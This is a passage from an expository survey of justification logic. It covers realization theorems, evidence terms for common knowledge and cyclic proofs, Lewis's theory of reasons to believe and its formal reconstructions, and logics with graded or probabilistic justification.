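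### Evidence that refers to itself

The last step of the procedure, which replaces placeholders with terms, can make a constant c evidence for a formula that contains c. This happens when c is evidence for an axiom with a placeholder and the term that replaces the placeholder contains c.

This happens with ¬□(P ∧ ¬□P). The theorem means that nobody can know "It is raining and I do not know that it is raining", a kind of sentence that the philosopher G.E. Moore made famous. The outer □ is negative and becomes x. The inner □ is positive and becomes c·x, where c is evidence that the conjunction implies P:

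1. x:(P ∧ ¬((c·x):P)), assumption
2. c:(P ∧ ¬((c·x):P) → P), from the constant specification
3. (c·x):P, from 2 and 1 by application
4. ¬((c·x):P), from 1 by factivity

Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the assumption is false, and its negation is the realization we wanted. In line 2, c is evidence for a formula that contains c.

Roman Kuznets, at first with Vladimir Brezhnev, proved that some theorems of S4 have no realization without such self-reference, that is, unless the constant specification contains an entry of the form c:A(c). The same is true of T and K4, but not of K. In a cut-free proof in K, the rule for □ adds a □ to every formula in the line at once. We can therefore finish the terms for the inner □s before we choose constants for the outer ones, and those constants can be new. In S4, we cannot always follow this order, because factivity lets us use the same formula both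 inside and outside a □, as in lines 1 and 4.

The self-reference looks harmless in itself. A logic textbook that supports every claim of the form "if A and B, then A" also supports such claims about itself. But because of self-reference, we cannot always build a constant specification in stages, with each constant supporting only formulas whose constants come from earlier stages.

### Two limits

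GL, the logic of formal provability, contains Löb's principle, □(□F → F) → □F. Factive evidence cannot satisfy this principle. If F is ⊥, a normal realization has the form x:(s:⊥ → ⊥) → t:⊥. The formula s:⊥ → ⊥ is an instance of factivity, so a total constant specification contains evidence c for it. Substituting c for x gives evidence for ⊥, and by factivity ⊥ would be true.

The obstacle is the combination with factivity. GL has no truth axiom, and Shamkanov proved a realization theorem for it in 2016, which he cites in *A realization theorem for the modal logic of transitive closure K+* (2025).

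Another difficulty arises when a logic already contains both □ and evidence terms. Artemov and Elena Nogina's logic S4LP combines S4 and LP for a single agent, with the bridge axiom t:F → □F. One of its theorems is an instance of sum:

> x:□P ∨ y:□P → (x+y):□P

Suppose x and y are statements by two witnesses, each of whom may have said that Zoe knows P. The first two □s are negative, so a normal realization needs different variables for them:

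> x:(z₁:P) ∨ y:(z₂:P) → (x+y):(t:P)

No term t makes this a theorem. The evidence x+y supports only what x or y supports. t has to be z₁ if only the first witness's statement is relevant, and z₂ if only the second's is. The formula becomes a theorem if we use the same variable z in all three places, but then we assume that both witnesses had the same evidence in mind. Fitting therefore studied a weaker property, *local realizability*, in *S4LP and Local Realizability*. In models with this property, every formula true at a world has a realization that is also true there, but the realization may differ from world to world.

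### Evidence that something is possible

In classical epistemic logic, ◇F ("F is possible, for all the agent knows") is short for ¬□¬F, so a procedure that supplies evidence terms for □ also covers ◇. In intuitionistic logic, ◇ cannot be defined this way, so it needs its own terms. In *Justification Logic for Constructive Modal Logic*, Kuznets, Marin and Straßburger introduced such terms, called *satisfiers*, and proved a realization theorem for a family of constructive modal logics.

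The formula t:F means that t is a proof of F. Similarly, m:F, where m is a satisfier, means roughly that m is a model in which F is true. For example, if Zoe cannot rule out that there is a dog in the yard, a world w1 in which there is one could be a satisfier.

Marin and Padhiar extended this work to IK, a stronger intuitionistic modal logic, and to its versions with truth, positive introspection or both. IK has more axioms about ◇ than the basic constructive logic, and it also has more theorems that do not mention ◇. Two of the axioms in their counterpart of IK connect proofs with satisfiers:

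> s:(F → G) → (m:F → (s⋆m):G)
>
> (m:F → t:G) → (m▷t):(F → G)

The first turns a model of F into a model of G, given a proof of F → G. The second derives a general proof of F → G from a connection between a particular model and a proof.

Marin, Padhiar and Shillito (2026), in *Intuitionistic Justification Logic, Semantically*, work out the example ◇(F → G) → (□F → ◇G). Let m be a satisfier for F → G, s a proof of F, and t a proof of F → ((F → G) → G). Then t·s is a proof of (F → G) → G, and (t·s)⋆m is a satisfier for G.

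The 2025 paper proves realization with cut-free nested sequents, so it gives a procedure for constructing the terms. The 2026 paper adds possible-worlds models for the counterpart of IK and uses them for a second proof.

### The wise men's evidence

Evidence for groups is no harder to handle if everybody shares it, as in Artemov's account. The procedure for S4 also works for his operator J, whose logics have cut-free proof systems. The puzzle of the three wise men shows what it can produce. All the premises begin with J in a negative position, so each gets a variable:

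| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| k, the king's announcement | P₁ ∨ P₂ ∨ P₃ |
| v and w, what the first man can see | ¬P₂ → K₁¬P₂ and ¬P₃ → K₁¬P₃ |
| u, what the second man can see | ¬P₃ → K₂¬P₃ |
| n₁ and n₂, the two answers | ¬K₁P₁ and ¬K₂P₂ |

Let b be shared evidence for the bridge axiom that takes us from k to the first man's knowledge. Then b·!k is evidence that he knows what the king announced. This fact, what he can see and his answer together imply P₂ ∨ P₃. If g is evidence for that implication, then the following term, which we can call m, is evidence for P₂ ∨ P₃:

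> m = (((g·(b·!k))·v)·w)·n₁

The second man knows P₂ ∨ P₃ too, by another instance of the bridge axiom, for which b′ is evidence. If h is evidence for the last logical step, then

> [((h·(b′·!m))·u)·n₂]:P₃

The formula J P₃ expresses only that the group has evidence that the third man's spot is white. The term also shows how the two answers contribute. The first answer, n₁, appears inside m because the second man's answer reveals the third man's colour only if the second man already knew P₂ ∨ P₃.

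### Why common knowledge resisted

In 2010, Bucheli and colleagues proved only the easier direction, the forgetful projection, for common knowledge with the induction principle. They found an obstacle to each method they considered for proving the converse.

One cut-free calculus has a rule that derives C F from the infinitely many premises E F, E E F, E E E F and so on. The proofs of these premises may yield different terms, but the term ind(t,s) needs a single piece of mutual evidence, s, that works at every level. We cannot get s by summing the terms from all the premises, because a sum has only finitely many parts.

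Another calculus needs only finitely many premises, because any formula that can be false is false in some finite model, which limits how many levels one has to check. Bucheli and colleagues still thought that its "somewhat unusual" structure made it hard to use. One problem is that induction requires a general step from each level to the next, and a proof of the first hundred levels need not contain one.

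Fitting proved realization theorems differently, using models instead of cut-free proofs and without constructing the terms. In outline, suppose that no realization of F is a theorem, and that no disjunction of realizations is either. The negations of all the realizations are then consistent with one another, so they are all true at some world of the model whose worlds are maximal consistent sets. One then shows that F is false at that world when we ignore the evidence function and read F as an ordinary modal formula. F is therefore not a theorem of the modal logic.

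Bucheli worked through this argument for common knowledge in his thesis. To show that F is false at the chosen world, he needed a special accessibility relation for C, which leads from w to v if everything that has common evidence at w is true at v. This relation can reach worlds that no chain of the agents' steps reaches, because the large model contains worlds with evidence at every finite level but no common evidence. C therefore does not mean common knowledge in this model, so F may be false there and still be a theorem.

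Logicians usually repair such a model by merging worlds until only finitely many remain. Here the worlds are sets of formulas with evidence terms, but the repaired model has to give the right truth values to formulas with K_i, E and C. Bucheli could not find a way to connect the two kinds of formula, though he had no trouble with the rest of the argument.

He and his colleagues saw more promise in a calculus whose rules have finitely many premises but whose proofs may have infinitely long branches. To prove C F in this calculus, one proves E F and E C F, and proving E C F leads back to C F. Even the proof of C(P ∨ ¬P) is therefore infinite. Internalization easily supplies a term for common evidence of P ∨ ¬P, but it was unclear how to get one from the infinite proof.

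### Proofs that return to their starting point

A finite *cyclic proof* can represent an infinite branch that keeps repeating. The proof stops at a suitable repetition and links back to the earlier line. *Intuitionistic Common Knowledge* (2026) contains a cyclic proof of the induction axiom for one agent, and Shamkanov gives a similar example.

Suppose P, E P and C(P → E P) are true at some world, and we want to prove C P there. We need to prove that P and C P are true at every world one step away. P is true at each of these worlds because E P is true at the first world. P → E P is also true there, so E P is too, and C(P → E P) remains true. To prove C P at the new world, we can therefore use the same three assumptions we started with, so the proof can link back to its first line.

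Without restrictions, circular reasoning could prove anything, so the rules for cyclic proofs require each trip around the circle to make progress. The circle here is acceptable because each trip moves one step further in the model and establishes P there.

Shamkanov used cyclic proofs to prove a realization theorem for K⁺, a close relative of the logic of common knowledge. K⁺ has two operators, written here as E and C. E F is true at a world if F is true at every world one step away, and C F is true if F is true at every world one or more steps away. K⁺ has no separate agents and no truth axiom, but C obeys an induction axiom. The evidence terms include head, tail and ind.

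Here the finite circle provides the single term that the infinitely many premises did not. Suppose that it proves C F. Each line in the circle describes a situation, in which everything on the left of the line is true and everything on the right, apart from C F, is false. Let H be the claim that one of these situations obtains. Shamkanov shows that whenever H is true, F and H are both true at every world one step away. Each line gives a term for this, and because the circle has finitely many lines, we can add all the terms up. If s is their sum, then

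> H → [s]_E(F ∧ H)

It follows by induction that there is common evidence for F whenever H is true. H has the same function as "both agents are on the call" in the earlier video call example, but here we read H directly from the proof.

The induction axiom itself, E P ∧ C(P → E P) → C P, shows why the sum matters. Both E's are negative, so a normal realization needs two variables, x₁ and x₂. But the version of the axiom with terms requires the same mutual evidence in both places. The sum x₁+x₂ satisfies this requirement. If d is common evidence that P → [x₂]_E P implies P → [x₁+x₂]_E P, the realization is

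> [x₁]_E P ∧ [y]_C(P → [x₂]_E P) → [ind(d·y, x₁+x₂)]_C P

Shamkanov chose K⁺ to reduce the number of details, and he believes that his method also works for common knowledge, though his May 2025 paper still describes realization for that logic as an open question. His optimism seems reasonable. In LP_h^C, one can add up mutual evidence agent by agent, so the step that combines the terms should still work. A full proof would also have to handle the separate agents and their truth and introspection axioms.

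Evidence terms may be harder to find for theorems about agents whose knowledge obeys S5. *Intuitionistic Dynamic Logic* (2026) presents a cyclic calculus for intuitionistic common knowledge among such agents that is incomplete without a restricted form of cut, whereas realization procedures normally start from cut-free proofs. Nested sequents might make the cuts unnecessary, but they can keep growing along an infinite branch, so the same sequent may never occur twice. The paper leaves open how to define a repetition in that case.

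### Logical omniscience and the length of a term

In logics that have a realization theorem, evidence terms can be used to measure how much reasoning a piece of knowledge requires. This bears on the problem of logical omniscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what an agent actually knows from what the agent could know in principle, and only the latter is closed under logical consequence.

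In 2006, Artemov and Kuznets proposed a test for logical omniscience based on proof size. An agent is not logically omniscient if, whenever the logic proves an assertion that the agent knows F, there is a proof of F whose size is at most polynomial in the length of that assertion.

Implicit knowledge fails this test, given a standard assumption about computation. Whenever F is a theorem of S4, so is □F, which is only one symbol longer. S4 would therefore pass only if all its theorems had proofs of polynomial size. A machine that can guess could then recognise any theorem quickly by guessing a proof and checking it. But recognising the theorems of S4 is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and most researchers doubt that guessing is enough to solve all such problems quickly.

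Explicit knowledge passes the logical omniscience test because the term already contains the outline of a proof. Where a plus sign joins two parts of the term, the proof uses whichever part supports the conclusion. So if t:F is a theorem of LP, F has a proof whose number of steps is at most polynomial in the length of t. If F has only long proofs, both t and the assertion t:F must be long too.

Artemov and Kuznets also applied the test to logics that contain both kinds of knowledge. In these logics, the same agent is logically omniscient with respect to K_i F but not t:F.

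One objection to this result is that terms only relocate the idealization. An agent who accepts the axioms of logic still has a term, however long, for every consequence of what the agent has evidence for. If knowing F means that t:F is true for some term t, the agent is as omniscient as before. The realization theorem strengthens this objection because it guarantees that S4 and LP match.

The objection is correct about agents with unlimited access to terms, but terms also let us describe agents with limited access. Suppose an agent can only use terms of up to ten symbols. If s is evidence for F → G, t is evidence for F, and each has five symbols, the agent can use both. But s·t has eleven symbols, so the agent can know F → G and F without knowing G. We cannot impose a similar limit on □G, because we could only measure the length of G, and a short formula may have only very long proofs.

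Any particular limit on the length of t would be somewhat arbitrary. Someone given only F may also need a very long search to find even a short t, though checking that t supports F is easy once they have it.

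## David Lewis's reasons to believe

In *Convention* (1969), the book that gave philosophers the term "common knowledge", David Lewis wanted to explain how people coordinate, for example by all driving on the right, when each person's choice depends on what they expect the others to do. His account of common knowledge is about what people have reason to believe rather than what they know. It relies on the fact that someone with limited time and memory can have good evidence for a conclusion and never draw it.

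Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, describes a reason to believe as a normative relation between a person and a claim, not a mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Common Knowledge* (2001) calls reasons to believe potential beliefs. A person can have reason to believe F without having thought about F. R_i F means "agent i has reason to believe F".

### A basis for common knowledge

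Take the video call between Bern and Calgary again. Let A be the situation in which both agents are on the call, looking at what appears to be a sunny street in Bern, and let F be "it is sunny in Bern". Lewis calls A a *basis* for common knowledge of F if A holds and meets three conditions:

- L1: Everyone has reason to believe that A holds.
- L2: A indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that A holds.
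- L3: A indicates to everyone that F.

A *indicates* F to agent i, written Ind_i(A, F), if, given a reason to believe A, agent i "would thereby have reason to believe" F.

The word "thereby" requires the reason for F to come, at least in part, from the reason for A. Without this word, we might read indication as the plain implication R_i A → R_i F, which is true whenever agent i has reason to believe F anyway. The video call would then indicate to both agents, for example, that Paris is in France.

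The definition does not guarantee that F is true. For example, a film crew might be lighting the street with lamps on a dark afternoon. Lewis conceded in 1978 that this made "common knowledge" an unfortunate name, and some later authors prefer "common reason to believe".

### The argument and its gap

Lewis argued that a basis generates reasons to believe at every level. His argument uses two principles. *Detachment* follows from the definition of indication:

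> Ind_i(A, F) ∧ R_i A → R_i F

The other principle is a premise about what A indicates concerning other people:

> Ind_i(A, R_j A) ∧ Ind_i(A, F) → Ind_i(A, R_j F)

For any agents i, j and k, the argument begins as follows:

1. Ind_i(A, F), by L3
2. R_i F, from 1 and L1 by detachment
3. Ind_i(A, R_j F), from L2 and 1 by the premise
4. R_i R_j F, from 3 and L1 by detachment
5. Ind_i(A, R_j R_k F), from L2 and 3 by the premise, since 3 also holds with k in place of j
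6. R_i R_j R_k F, from 5 and L1 by detachment

Each further level takes two more lines. Vromen calls the general result Lewis's theorem.

Lewis supported the premise, without proving it, by supposing that the agents have reason to believe that they share inductive standards and background information, so that A indicates the same things to all of them. The premise can fail when they have no such reason. For example, suppose both agents can see a flag on a building, and agent 1 knows that it flies only on public holidays. The scene indicates to agent 1 that today is a holiday and that agent 2 has reason to believe that the flag is flying. But if agent 1 thinks that agent 2 doesn't know when the flag flies, the scene does not indicate to agent 1 that agent 2 has reason to believe that today is a holiday.

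### Assuming the missing principles

Cubitt and Sugden (2003), in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*, valued Lewis's theory because it can explain how common knowledge arises. In their reconstruction, each agent i endorses a "logic of reasoning", which may include inductive as well as deductive rules. Agent i has reason to believe whatever is true within that logic, and A indicates F to i if the logic has a rule for inferring F from A.

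They split Lewis's premise into two axioms:

> Shared standards: Ind_i(A, G) → R_i Ind_j(A, G)
>
> Lifting: Ind_i(A, R_j A) ∧ R_i Ind_j(A, F) → Ind_i(A, R_j F)

By the shared-standards axiom, if A indicates G to one agent, that agent has reason to believe that A indicates G to the others. The argument needs this axiom only when G is F itself or a claim such as R_j F or R_j R_k F. In the flag example, the axiom fails and lifting is harmless.

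Lifting lets agent i extend an inference about agent j's reasons to believe. If i has reason to believe that j could infer F from A, then i has reason to believe that R_j A implies R_j F. So if i can infer R_j A from A, i can also infer R_j F from A. This attributes deductive reasoning to i but assumes nothing about what i thinks of j's deductive powers.

Lewis's premise follows immediately from the two axioms, and the whole hierarchy follows if detachment is added as a third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* sets out the first three levels line by line.

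Vromen has two objections to a logic of reasoning. Cubitt and Sugden later required such a logic to be consistent, so nobody can have reasons both for and against a claim. People plainly do have such reasons, for example about whether Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist. In such a logic, everyone also has reason to believe every tautology. Detachment and lifting are axioms here, but it would be better to derive them from an account of what reasons are.

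### An attempt with possible worlds

In 2005 Giacomo Sillari tried to prove Lewis's theorem with possible worlds. He treated R_i as an ordinary belief operator and defined Ind_i(A, F) as true at a world w if R_i A and A → F are both true at w.

However, A → F can be true at w for reasons unrelated to the agent's information. Vromen shows with a two-world model that this clause conflicts with detachment, which Sillari also assumes. To illustrate the model, let w be the actual world and v the only world accessible to the agents from either world. They are on the call in both worlds, so A is true at both. Let F be "it is snowing in Oslo", which is true at w and false at v. A → F is true at w simply because it is snowing in Oslo. So the call indicates to both agents that it is snowing there, and detachment would give them reason to believe it. But they have no such reason, because F is false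 at v. If we kept both the clause and detachment, anyone with reason to believe A would have reason to believe every truth.

Sillari's proof of Lewis's theorem has a related problem. He defines common reason to believe F as the truth of F at the end of every chain of accessible worlds, and his proof applies Lewis's conditions again at each world along the chain. If the conditions hold only at the actual world, this step is invalid, and the Oslo model is a counterexample to the theorem. If they hold at all worlds, F follows at every accessible world by detachment alone, so the induction is unnecessary.

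### Reasons as terms

Vromen's own reconstruction starts from Lewis's statement that j would have reason to believe the conclusion, "this reason being j's reason to believe that A holds". Reasons that can be the same or different are objects of a sort, so the logic should have terms for them.

The language has sentence letters, → and ∧, terms for reasons, and two further kinds of formula. In the notation used here, [r]_i F means that r is agent i's reason to believe F, and ∃r([r]_i F) means that agent i has some reason to believe F. The only operation on reasons is application:

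> From [s]_i(F → G) and [t]_i F, infer [s·t]_i G.

There is no factivity, since F may be false. Vromen also leaves out sum, because new information can defeat a reason to believe. The agents need not accept every tautology. It is enough for each agent to have reasons a, b and c for all instances of three principles:

- a supports F → (G → F∧G).
- b supports (F → G) ∧ (G → H) → (F → H).
- c supports R_j(F → G) → (R_j F → R_j G).

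The two notions that Cubitt and Sugden left as primitives now have definitions. R_i F is short for ∃r([r]_i F), and Ind_i(A, F) is short for R_i(A → F). So A indicates F to someone who has a reason to believe that A implies F.

Detachment follows from a single use of application. If A indicates F to agent i, there is a reason s such that [s]_i(A → F). If i has reason to believe A, there is a reason r such that [r]_i A. Application then gives [s·r]_i F. The new reason s·r contains r, which is how Vromen explains Lewis's word "thereby".

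Lifting takes longer. Its two assumptions provide reasons p and q:

1. [p]_i(A → R_j A), because A indicates R_j A to i
2. [q]_i R_j(A → F), because i has reason to believe that A indicates F to j
3. [c·q]_i(R_j A → R_j F), from the principle for c and 2
4. [(a·p)·(c·q)]_i((A → R_j A) ∧ (R_j A → R_j F)), from the principle for a, 1 and 3
5. [b·((a·p)·(c·q))]_i(A → R_j F), from the principle for b and 4

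Line 5 means that A indicates R_j F to i. Agent i does not need to identify j's reason, because R_j F requires only that j has one.

In *Lewis on common knowledge* (2026), a talk at the University of Amsterdam, Vromen presented all three reconstructions in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Cubitt and Sugden's first steps are correct given their axioms, and detachment and lifting are theorems of Vromen's logic. Machine-checked counterexamples show that some of Sillari's key axioms are invalid and that his main theorem either fails or holds vacuously. Sillari does not seem to have replied in print. The Lean proofs show what follows from the definitions, but not whether the definitions capture what Lewis meant.

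Vromen's definition of indication may be too broad. Suppose that agent 2 has a reason u to believe that Paris is in France (F), and also accepts the tautology F → (A → F) for some reason k. Then k·u is a reason to believe that if A holds, Paris is in France. By Vromen's definition, the video call therefore indicates to agent 2 that Paris is in France, which "thereby" was supposed to exclude. The corresponding reason (k·u)·r does contain r, the reason to believe A, but r contributes nothing. Vromen's three principles do not include this tautology, so the problem does not arise for agents who accept nothing else. But the definition should also work for agents who accept a simple truth of logic.

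### What the agents must share

Vromen proves lifting but still assumes shared standards, which now has the form

> R_i(A → G) → R_i R_j(A → G)

This is the unproved part of Lewis's premise. No logic of reasons could prove it for all cases, because it is false in the flag example. It is a factual assumption about the group, and it is reasonable in the example of sunshine on a video call.

In one respect, Lewis starts from weaker assumptions than the operation ind(t,s) needs, since ind(t,s) requires evidence that is already common. L1 to L3 mention only individual reasons and what A indicates to individuals. However, the agents need shared standards again at every level, for F, for R_j F, for R_j R_k F and so on.

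Namachivayam (2026), in *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge*, tries to do without most such background assumptions. Each agent receives their own evidence and has a limit on how often they are willing to change their mind. Suppose that Alice has to keep enough collateral in an account that Bob can check at any time. Bob can never settle whether the account will eventually stay above the required level for good. But if he is willing to change his mind five times, he can settle whether it will do so after at most two dips below that level. Seeing enough money in the account at the start gives him *inductive* reason to believe that it will stay above the level after at most two dips. If this belief is true, he can keep it, and therefore also the weaker belief that the account will eventually stay above the level.

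In this system, W indicates P to an agent if P follows from W together with any true evidence that gives the agent inductive reason to believe W. Agents can therefore have quite different standards. Namachivayam replaces the shared-standards axiom with an infinite list of requirements. W must indicate to everyone both that everyone has inductive reason to believe W and that W indicates P to everyone. W must also indicate to everyone that it does this, and so on. An induction rule can establish the whole list at once, but the definition loses the finite form that made Lewis's conditions attractive.

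Namachivayam also thinks that Lewis asks for too much by requiring a single basis that works for everybody. Such a basis is sufficient for common knowledge but not necessary, since the agents may have different true reasons at each level. Namachivayam proposes a fixed point instead. P can become common inductive knowledge if a certain condition holds, namely the weakest one that implies P and that everyone can inductively know whenever it is true.

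### Infinite hierarchies and finite minds

A standard objection to common knowledge is that no human mind could hold infinitely many beliefs about other people's beliefs. Lewis replied that these levels of belief form "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning". Vromen's definition fits this reply well, because R_i F is true if a suitable reason exists, whether or not agent i has ever constructed it.

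The objection may be weaker than it looks. Lederman (2017), in *Uncommon Knowledge*, points out that for every number n above zero, he knows that there are not exactly n unicorns. So people can know infinitely many things without any special mental capacity. If that is right, the infinite number of levels does not justify preferring reasons to beliefs, although even the fifth level may still be hard to think about.

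Reasons to believe are not enough to explain conventions, however, because people act on what they actually believe. Lewis held that people come to believe what they have reason to believe if they are rational enough. Higher levels of belief require more rationality, and also more reason to think that others are rational. He therefore expected people to form only the first few levels.

Cubitt and Sugden worked out what would happen without this limit. They accept that nobody reasons faultlessly, but they assume that everybody does, believing everything they have reason to believe, and that A is also a basis for common knowledge that everybody does. If agent i has reason to believe R_j F, then i has reason to believe that j believes F, and so i believes that j believes F. Repeating this step leads to common belief, given two more axioms that let the agents combine what A indicates and draw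 consequences from it.

Sillari adopts Fagin and Halpern's awareness lists, so that an agent believes F if they have reason to believe F and F is on their list. The list can stop at any level, but the modeler has to write it. Cédric Paternotte objected that this explains little about rationality. In *Being realistic about common knowledge*, he gives a Lewisian definition of common knowledge for agents with limited minds and shows that it is equivalent to a probabilistic form of common belief.

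Vromen suggests that terms could explain why higher levels are harder to believe, since the reasons get more complex at each step. The proof only partly supports this. At the second level, agent i's reason for R_j F is (b·((a·p)·(c·q)))·r. At the third level, the reason for R_j R_k F has the same form, with a new reason q′ in place of q. The shared standards axiom guarantees that q′ exists but does not specify how it relates to the earlier reasons. The terms would grow if q′ contained the reason from the level below, which a version of the axiom with explicit terms could require.

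### The sailboat and what is public

Many authors have used common knowledge to explain what it is for something to be public. Lederman argues that this explanation is mistaken even for perfect reasoners. In his example, Roman and Columba are in a game show, where they can see each other's faces and a toy sailboat with a mast 100 cm tall. The hosts replace it with another boat. If the new mast is taller and both contestants press a button, each wins $1,000. If it isn't taller, or if only one contestant presses, whoever pressed pays $100. The new mast is 300 cm tall. It seems obvious that the contestants have public information that it is taller than 100 cm.

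But the same mast can look slightly different to different people. If it looks 300 cm tall to Roman, then for all he knows it looks 299 cm tall to Columba. He also knows that if it looks 299 cm tall to her, then for all she knows it looks 298 cm tall to him. After 200 such steps, the chain of "for all Roman knows, for all Columba knows …" ends with the mast looking only 100 cm tall. Roman and Columba therefore do not have common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm. Lederman directs this argument at Lewis, among others, because Lewis's conditions are supposed to lead to common knowledge among ideal agents.

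Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, accept the argument about knowledge and use it to support Lewis. They hold that to be public is to be common knowledge in Lewis's sense, and that one can have reason to believe a claim without ruling out that it is false. The basis, the contestants' shared view of the stage, gives them reasons at every level to believe that the mast is taller than 100 cm. It also gives Roman reason to believe that *if* the mast is a little shorter than it looks, Columba has reason to believe that its height falls in a range that extends lower still. This conditional would be a problem only if Roman had reason to believe that the mast is shorter than it looks, and he merely fails to rule that out.

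They support this with a model in which each contestant ranks worlds by plausibility. Knowledge requires truth at every world a contestant considers possible, which makes it vulnerable to Lederman's chain, whereas reason to believe requires truth only at the most plausible worlds. The actual world, where the mast is 300 cm tall, is the most plausible one for both contestants, and it remains so at every level of "has reason to believe that the other has reason to believe".

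The model shows that the two claims are consistent, which is all that Bozdag and Roy want from it. One part of the model stands for the shared environment that serves as the basis, but the model does not explicitly represent that this basis meets Lewis's conditions. The claims are also consistent in the model because both contestants have reason to believe the exact height of the mast, and reason to believe that the other has such a reason. The worlds specify only how tall the mast is, not how tall it looks to each contestant, and Lederman's problem arose from how tall it looks.

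Lederman thinks that a slight variant of his argument also rules out common belief. Bozdag and Roy do not want to rely on contestants who fail to form beliefs they have reason to form. If it is public that both contestants form every belief they have reason to form, Cubitt and Sugden's result implies that they have common belief that the mast is taller than 100 cm. Bozdag and Roy must therefore reject some step of the variant, presumably by holding that Roman can reasonably believe that the mast does not look a centimetre shorter to Columba. Ordinary eyesight does not seem to justify that belief.

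## Degrees of justification

In the logics described so far, a term either is or is not evidence for a claim. Much ordinary evidence is weak, however, so several logicians have added degrees to justification assertions. The formula t:^r F means that t is evidence of degree at least r for F, where r is a number from 0 to 1.

"Weak evidence" can mean different things. Let F be "it is sunny in Bern", and compare three cases:

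- A bulletin gives a 90% chance of sunshine today. It bears on F but supports it only partially. This is *partial support*.
- A bulletin forecasts sunshine without qualification, but the date is smudged, and there is a 10% chance that it is last week's. If it is today's, it is evidence for F, and otherwise it is not evidence at all. This is *doubtful evidence*.
- Somebody in Bern looks up at a thin veil of cloud. They can see exactly what the sky is like, but "sunny" describes it only fairly well. This is a *vague claim*.

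Doder, Ognjanović and colleagues distinguish partial support from doubtful evidence in *Incomplete Information and Justifications*. Lurie (2018) follows the logician Giangiacomo Gerla in distinguishing uncertainty from vagueness in *Probabilistic Justification Logic*. More information could remove the uncertainty about the smudged bulletin, but it would not settle whether to call a hazy sky sunny, because "sunny" is vague.

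Most existing logics fit one of these cases better than the others. In Milnikel's *The Logic of Uncertain Justifications* (2013), r is the speaker's confidence that t is evidence for F, which suggests doubtful evidence. The logic PJ, introduced in *First Steps towards Probabilistic Justification Logic* by Kokkinis, Maksimović and colleagues, is also about doubtful evidence. In *Justification Logics in a Fuzzy Setting* (2014), Ghari aims to represent evidence that is only partly convincing, but his fuzzy logics are better suited to vague claims. Fan and Liau's *A Logic for Reasoning About Justified Uncertain Beliefs* (2015) measures partial support by possibility, while Lurie's own logic, pr-LP, measures it by probability.

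The differences matter as soon as an agent draws a conclusion. Suppose that s is evidence of degree 0.9 for A → B, and t is evidence of degree 0.9 for A. The logics assign different degrees to s·t as evidence for B:

| Logic | What the degree measures | Degree of s·t for B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain justifications | confidence that t is evidence for F | at least 0.81 |
| PJ | the probability that t is evidence for F | at least 0.8 |
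| Fuzzy logics | how true t:F is | at least 0.8, 0.81 or 0.9, depending on the version |
| Possibilistic logic | how certain F is, given t | at least 0.9 |
| pr-LP | how probable t makes F | at least 0.8 |

### Multiplying the degrees

Milnikel keeps classical propositional logic and replaces t:F with t:^r F, for rational numbers r above 0 and up to 1. There are three axioms for evidence:

- **Application:** s:^p(F → G) → (t:^q F → (s·t):^(p×q) G)
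- **Sum:** if s or t is evidence for F of degree at least r, so is s+t
- **Weakening:** t:^p F → t:^q F, if p is at least q

Constants are evidence of degree 1 for the axioms. By the application axiom, s·t is evidence for B of degree 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The models are Fitting models in which the evidence function gives each term and formula an interval of degrees starting at 0, such as the numbers up to and including 0.9. The formula t:^r F is true at a world if F is true at every accessible world and r is in the interval for t and F. If the interval instead leaves out its upper end, t is evidence for F of every degree below 0.9 but not of degree 0.9. Milnikel proved strong completeness, which means that every consistent set of formulas, even an infinite one, has a model.

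Only the evidence half of the truth clause has degrees. Even t:^0.1 F requires F to be true at every accessible world, so an agent with very weak evidence for F still believes F outright.

Lurie objects that the degrees need not obey the laws of probability, because a constant c can be evidence of degree 0.7 for both A and ¬A. If c made A 70% probable, it would make ¬A only 30% probable. The objection is good if the degree measures partial support. If it measures confidence that c is evidence, the two degrees are compatible, since a long and muddled document may well contain evidence for both.

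In Milnikel's models, this can happen only at a world from which no world is accessible, because A and ¬A would both have to be true at any accessible world. Requiring every world to have at least one accessible world would exclude this case, but it would also prevent c from being evidence of degree 0.7 for A and 0.3 for ¬A, which the laws of probability allow.

### The probability that something is evidence

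Kokkinis (2019), in *The Complexity of Satisfiability in Non-Iterated and Iterated Probabilistic Logics*, gives an example of doubtful evidence from two sources. An agent reads F in a reliable newspaper, s, and hears it from an unreliable neighbour, t. In PJ one can write

> P≥0.8(s:F) and P≥0.2(t:F)

P≥r means "the probability is at least r". Kokkinis considers the alternative s → P≥0.8 F and rejects it for two reasons. It treats s as a statement that has to be true, although people can believe things for false reasons, and it applies the uncertainty to F rather than to the claim that s justifies F.

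PJ has two layers. The lower layer consists of the formulas of the basic logic J, and the upper layer consists of statements P≥r α, where α is a lower-layer formula, and combinations of such statements. P cannot occur inside another P or after an evidence term.

A model is a collection of worlds with a probability measure. Each world is a single-world model of J, so it determines which assertions t:F are true there. The formula P≥r(t:F) is true if the worlds where t:F is true have a total probability of at least r. Since J lacks factivity, a high probability for t:F does not make F itself probable, and F could even be false at every world.

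The axioms for P are ordinary laws of probability. For example, if α and β cannot both be true, the probability of "α or β" is at least the sum of their probabilities. One rule gives every theorem of J probability 1. Another rule, which has infinitely many premises, lets one conclude that the probability of α is at least r if one can prove that it is at least r − 1/k for every large enough whole number k.

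A finite proof could not replace the last rule. Suppose we assume, for each number below 0.9, that the probability of t:F is at least that number, and also that the probability is below 0.9. No probability fits all these assumptions, but any finite set of them is consistent. Milnikel doesn't need such a rule because his intervals can leave out their upper end. Kokkinis and colleagues use the rule to prove strong completeness for PJ.

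A larger logic, PPJ, removes the separation between the layers. If F is "the coin lands tails", then P≥0.8 P≥0.6 F can describe a coin that is probably counterfeit. In PPJ, evidence can also support a statement about probability, as in t:(P≥0.9 F).

This bears on a complaint of Lurie's. He argues that the probabilistic logics have no good formula for probabilistic justification, since P does not express justification and t:F does not show whether the justification is certain. That is a fair description of PJ. But in PPJ, t:(P≥0.9 F) seems a reasonable way to express partial support, since it describes a bulletin that gives a 90% chance of sunshine. If c is evidence for the law of probability

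> P≥0.9(A → B) → (P≥0.9 A → P≥0.8 B)

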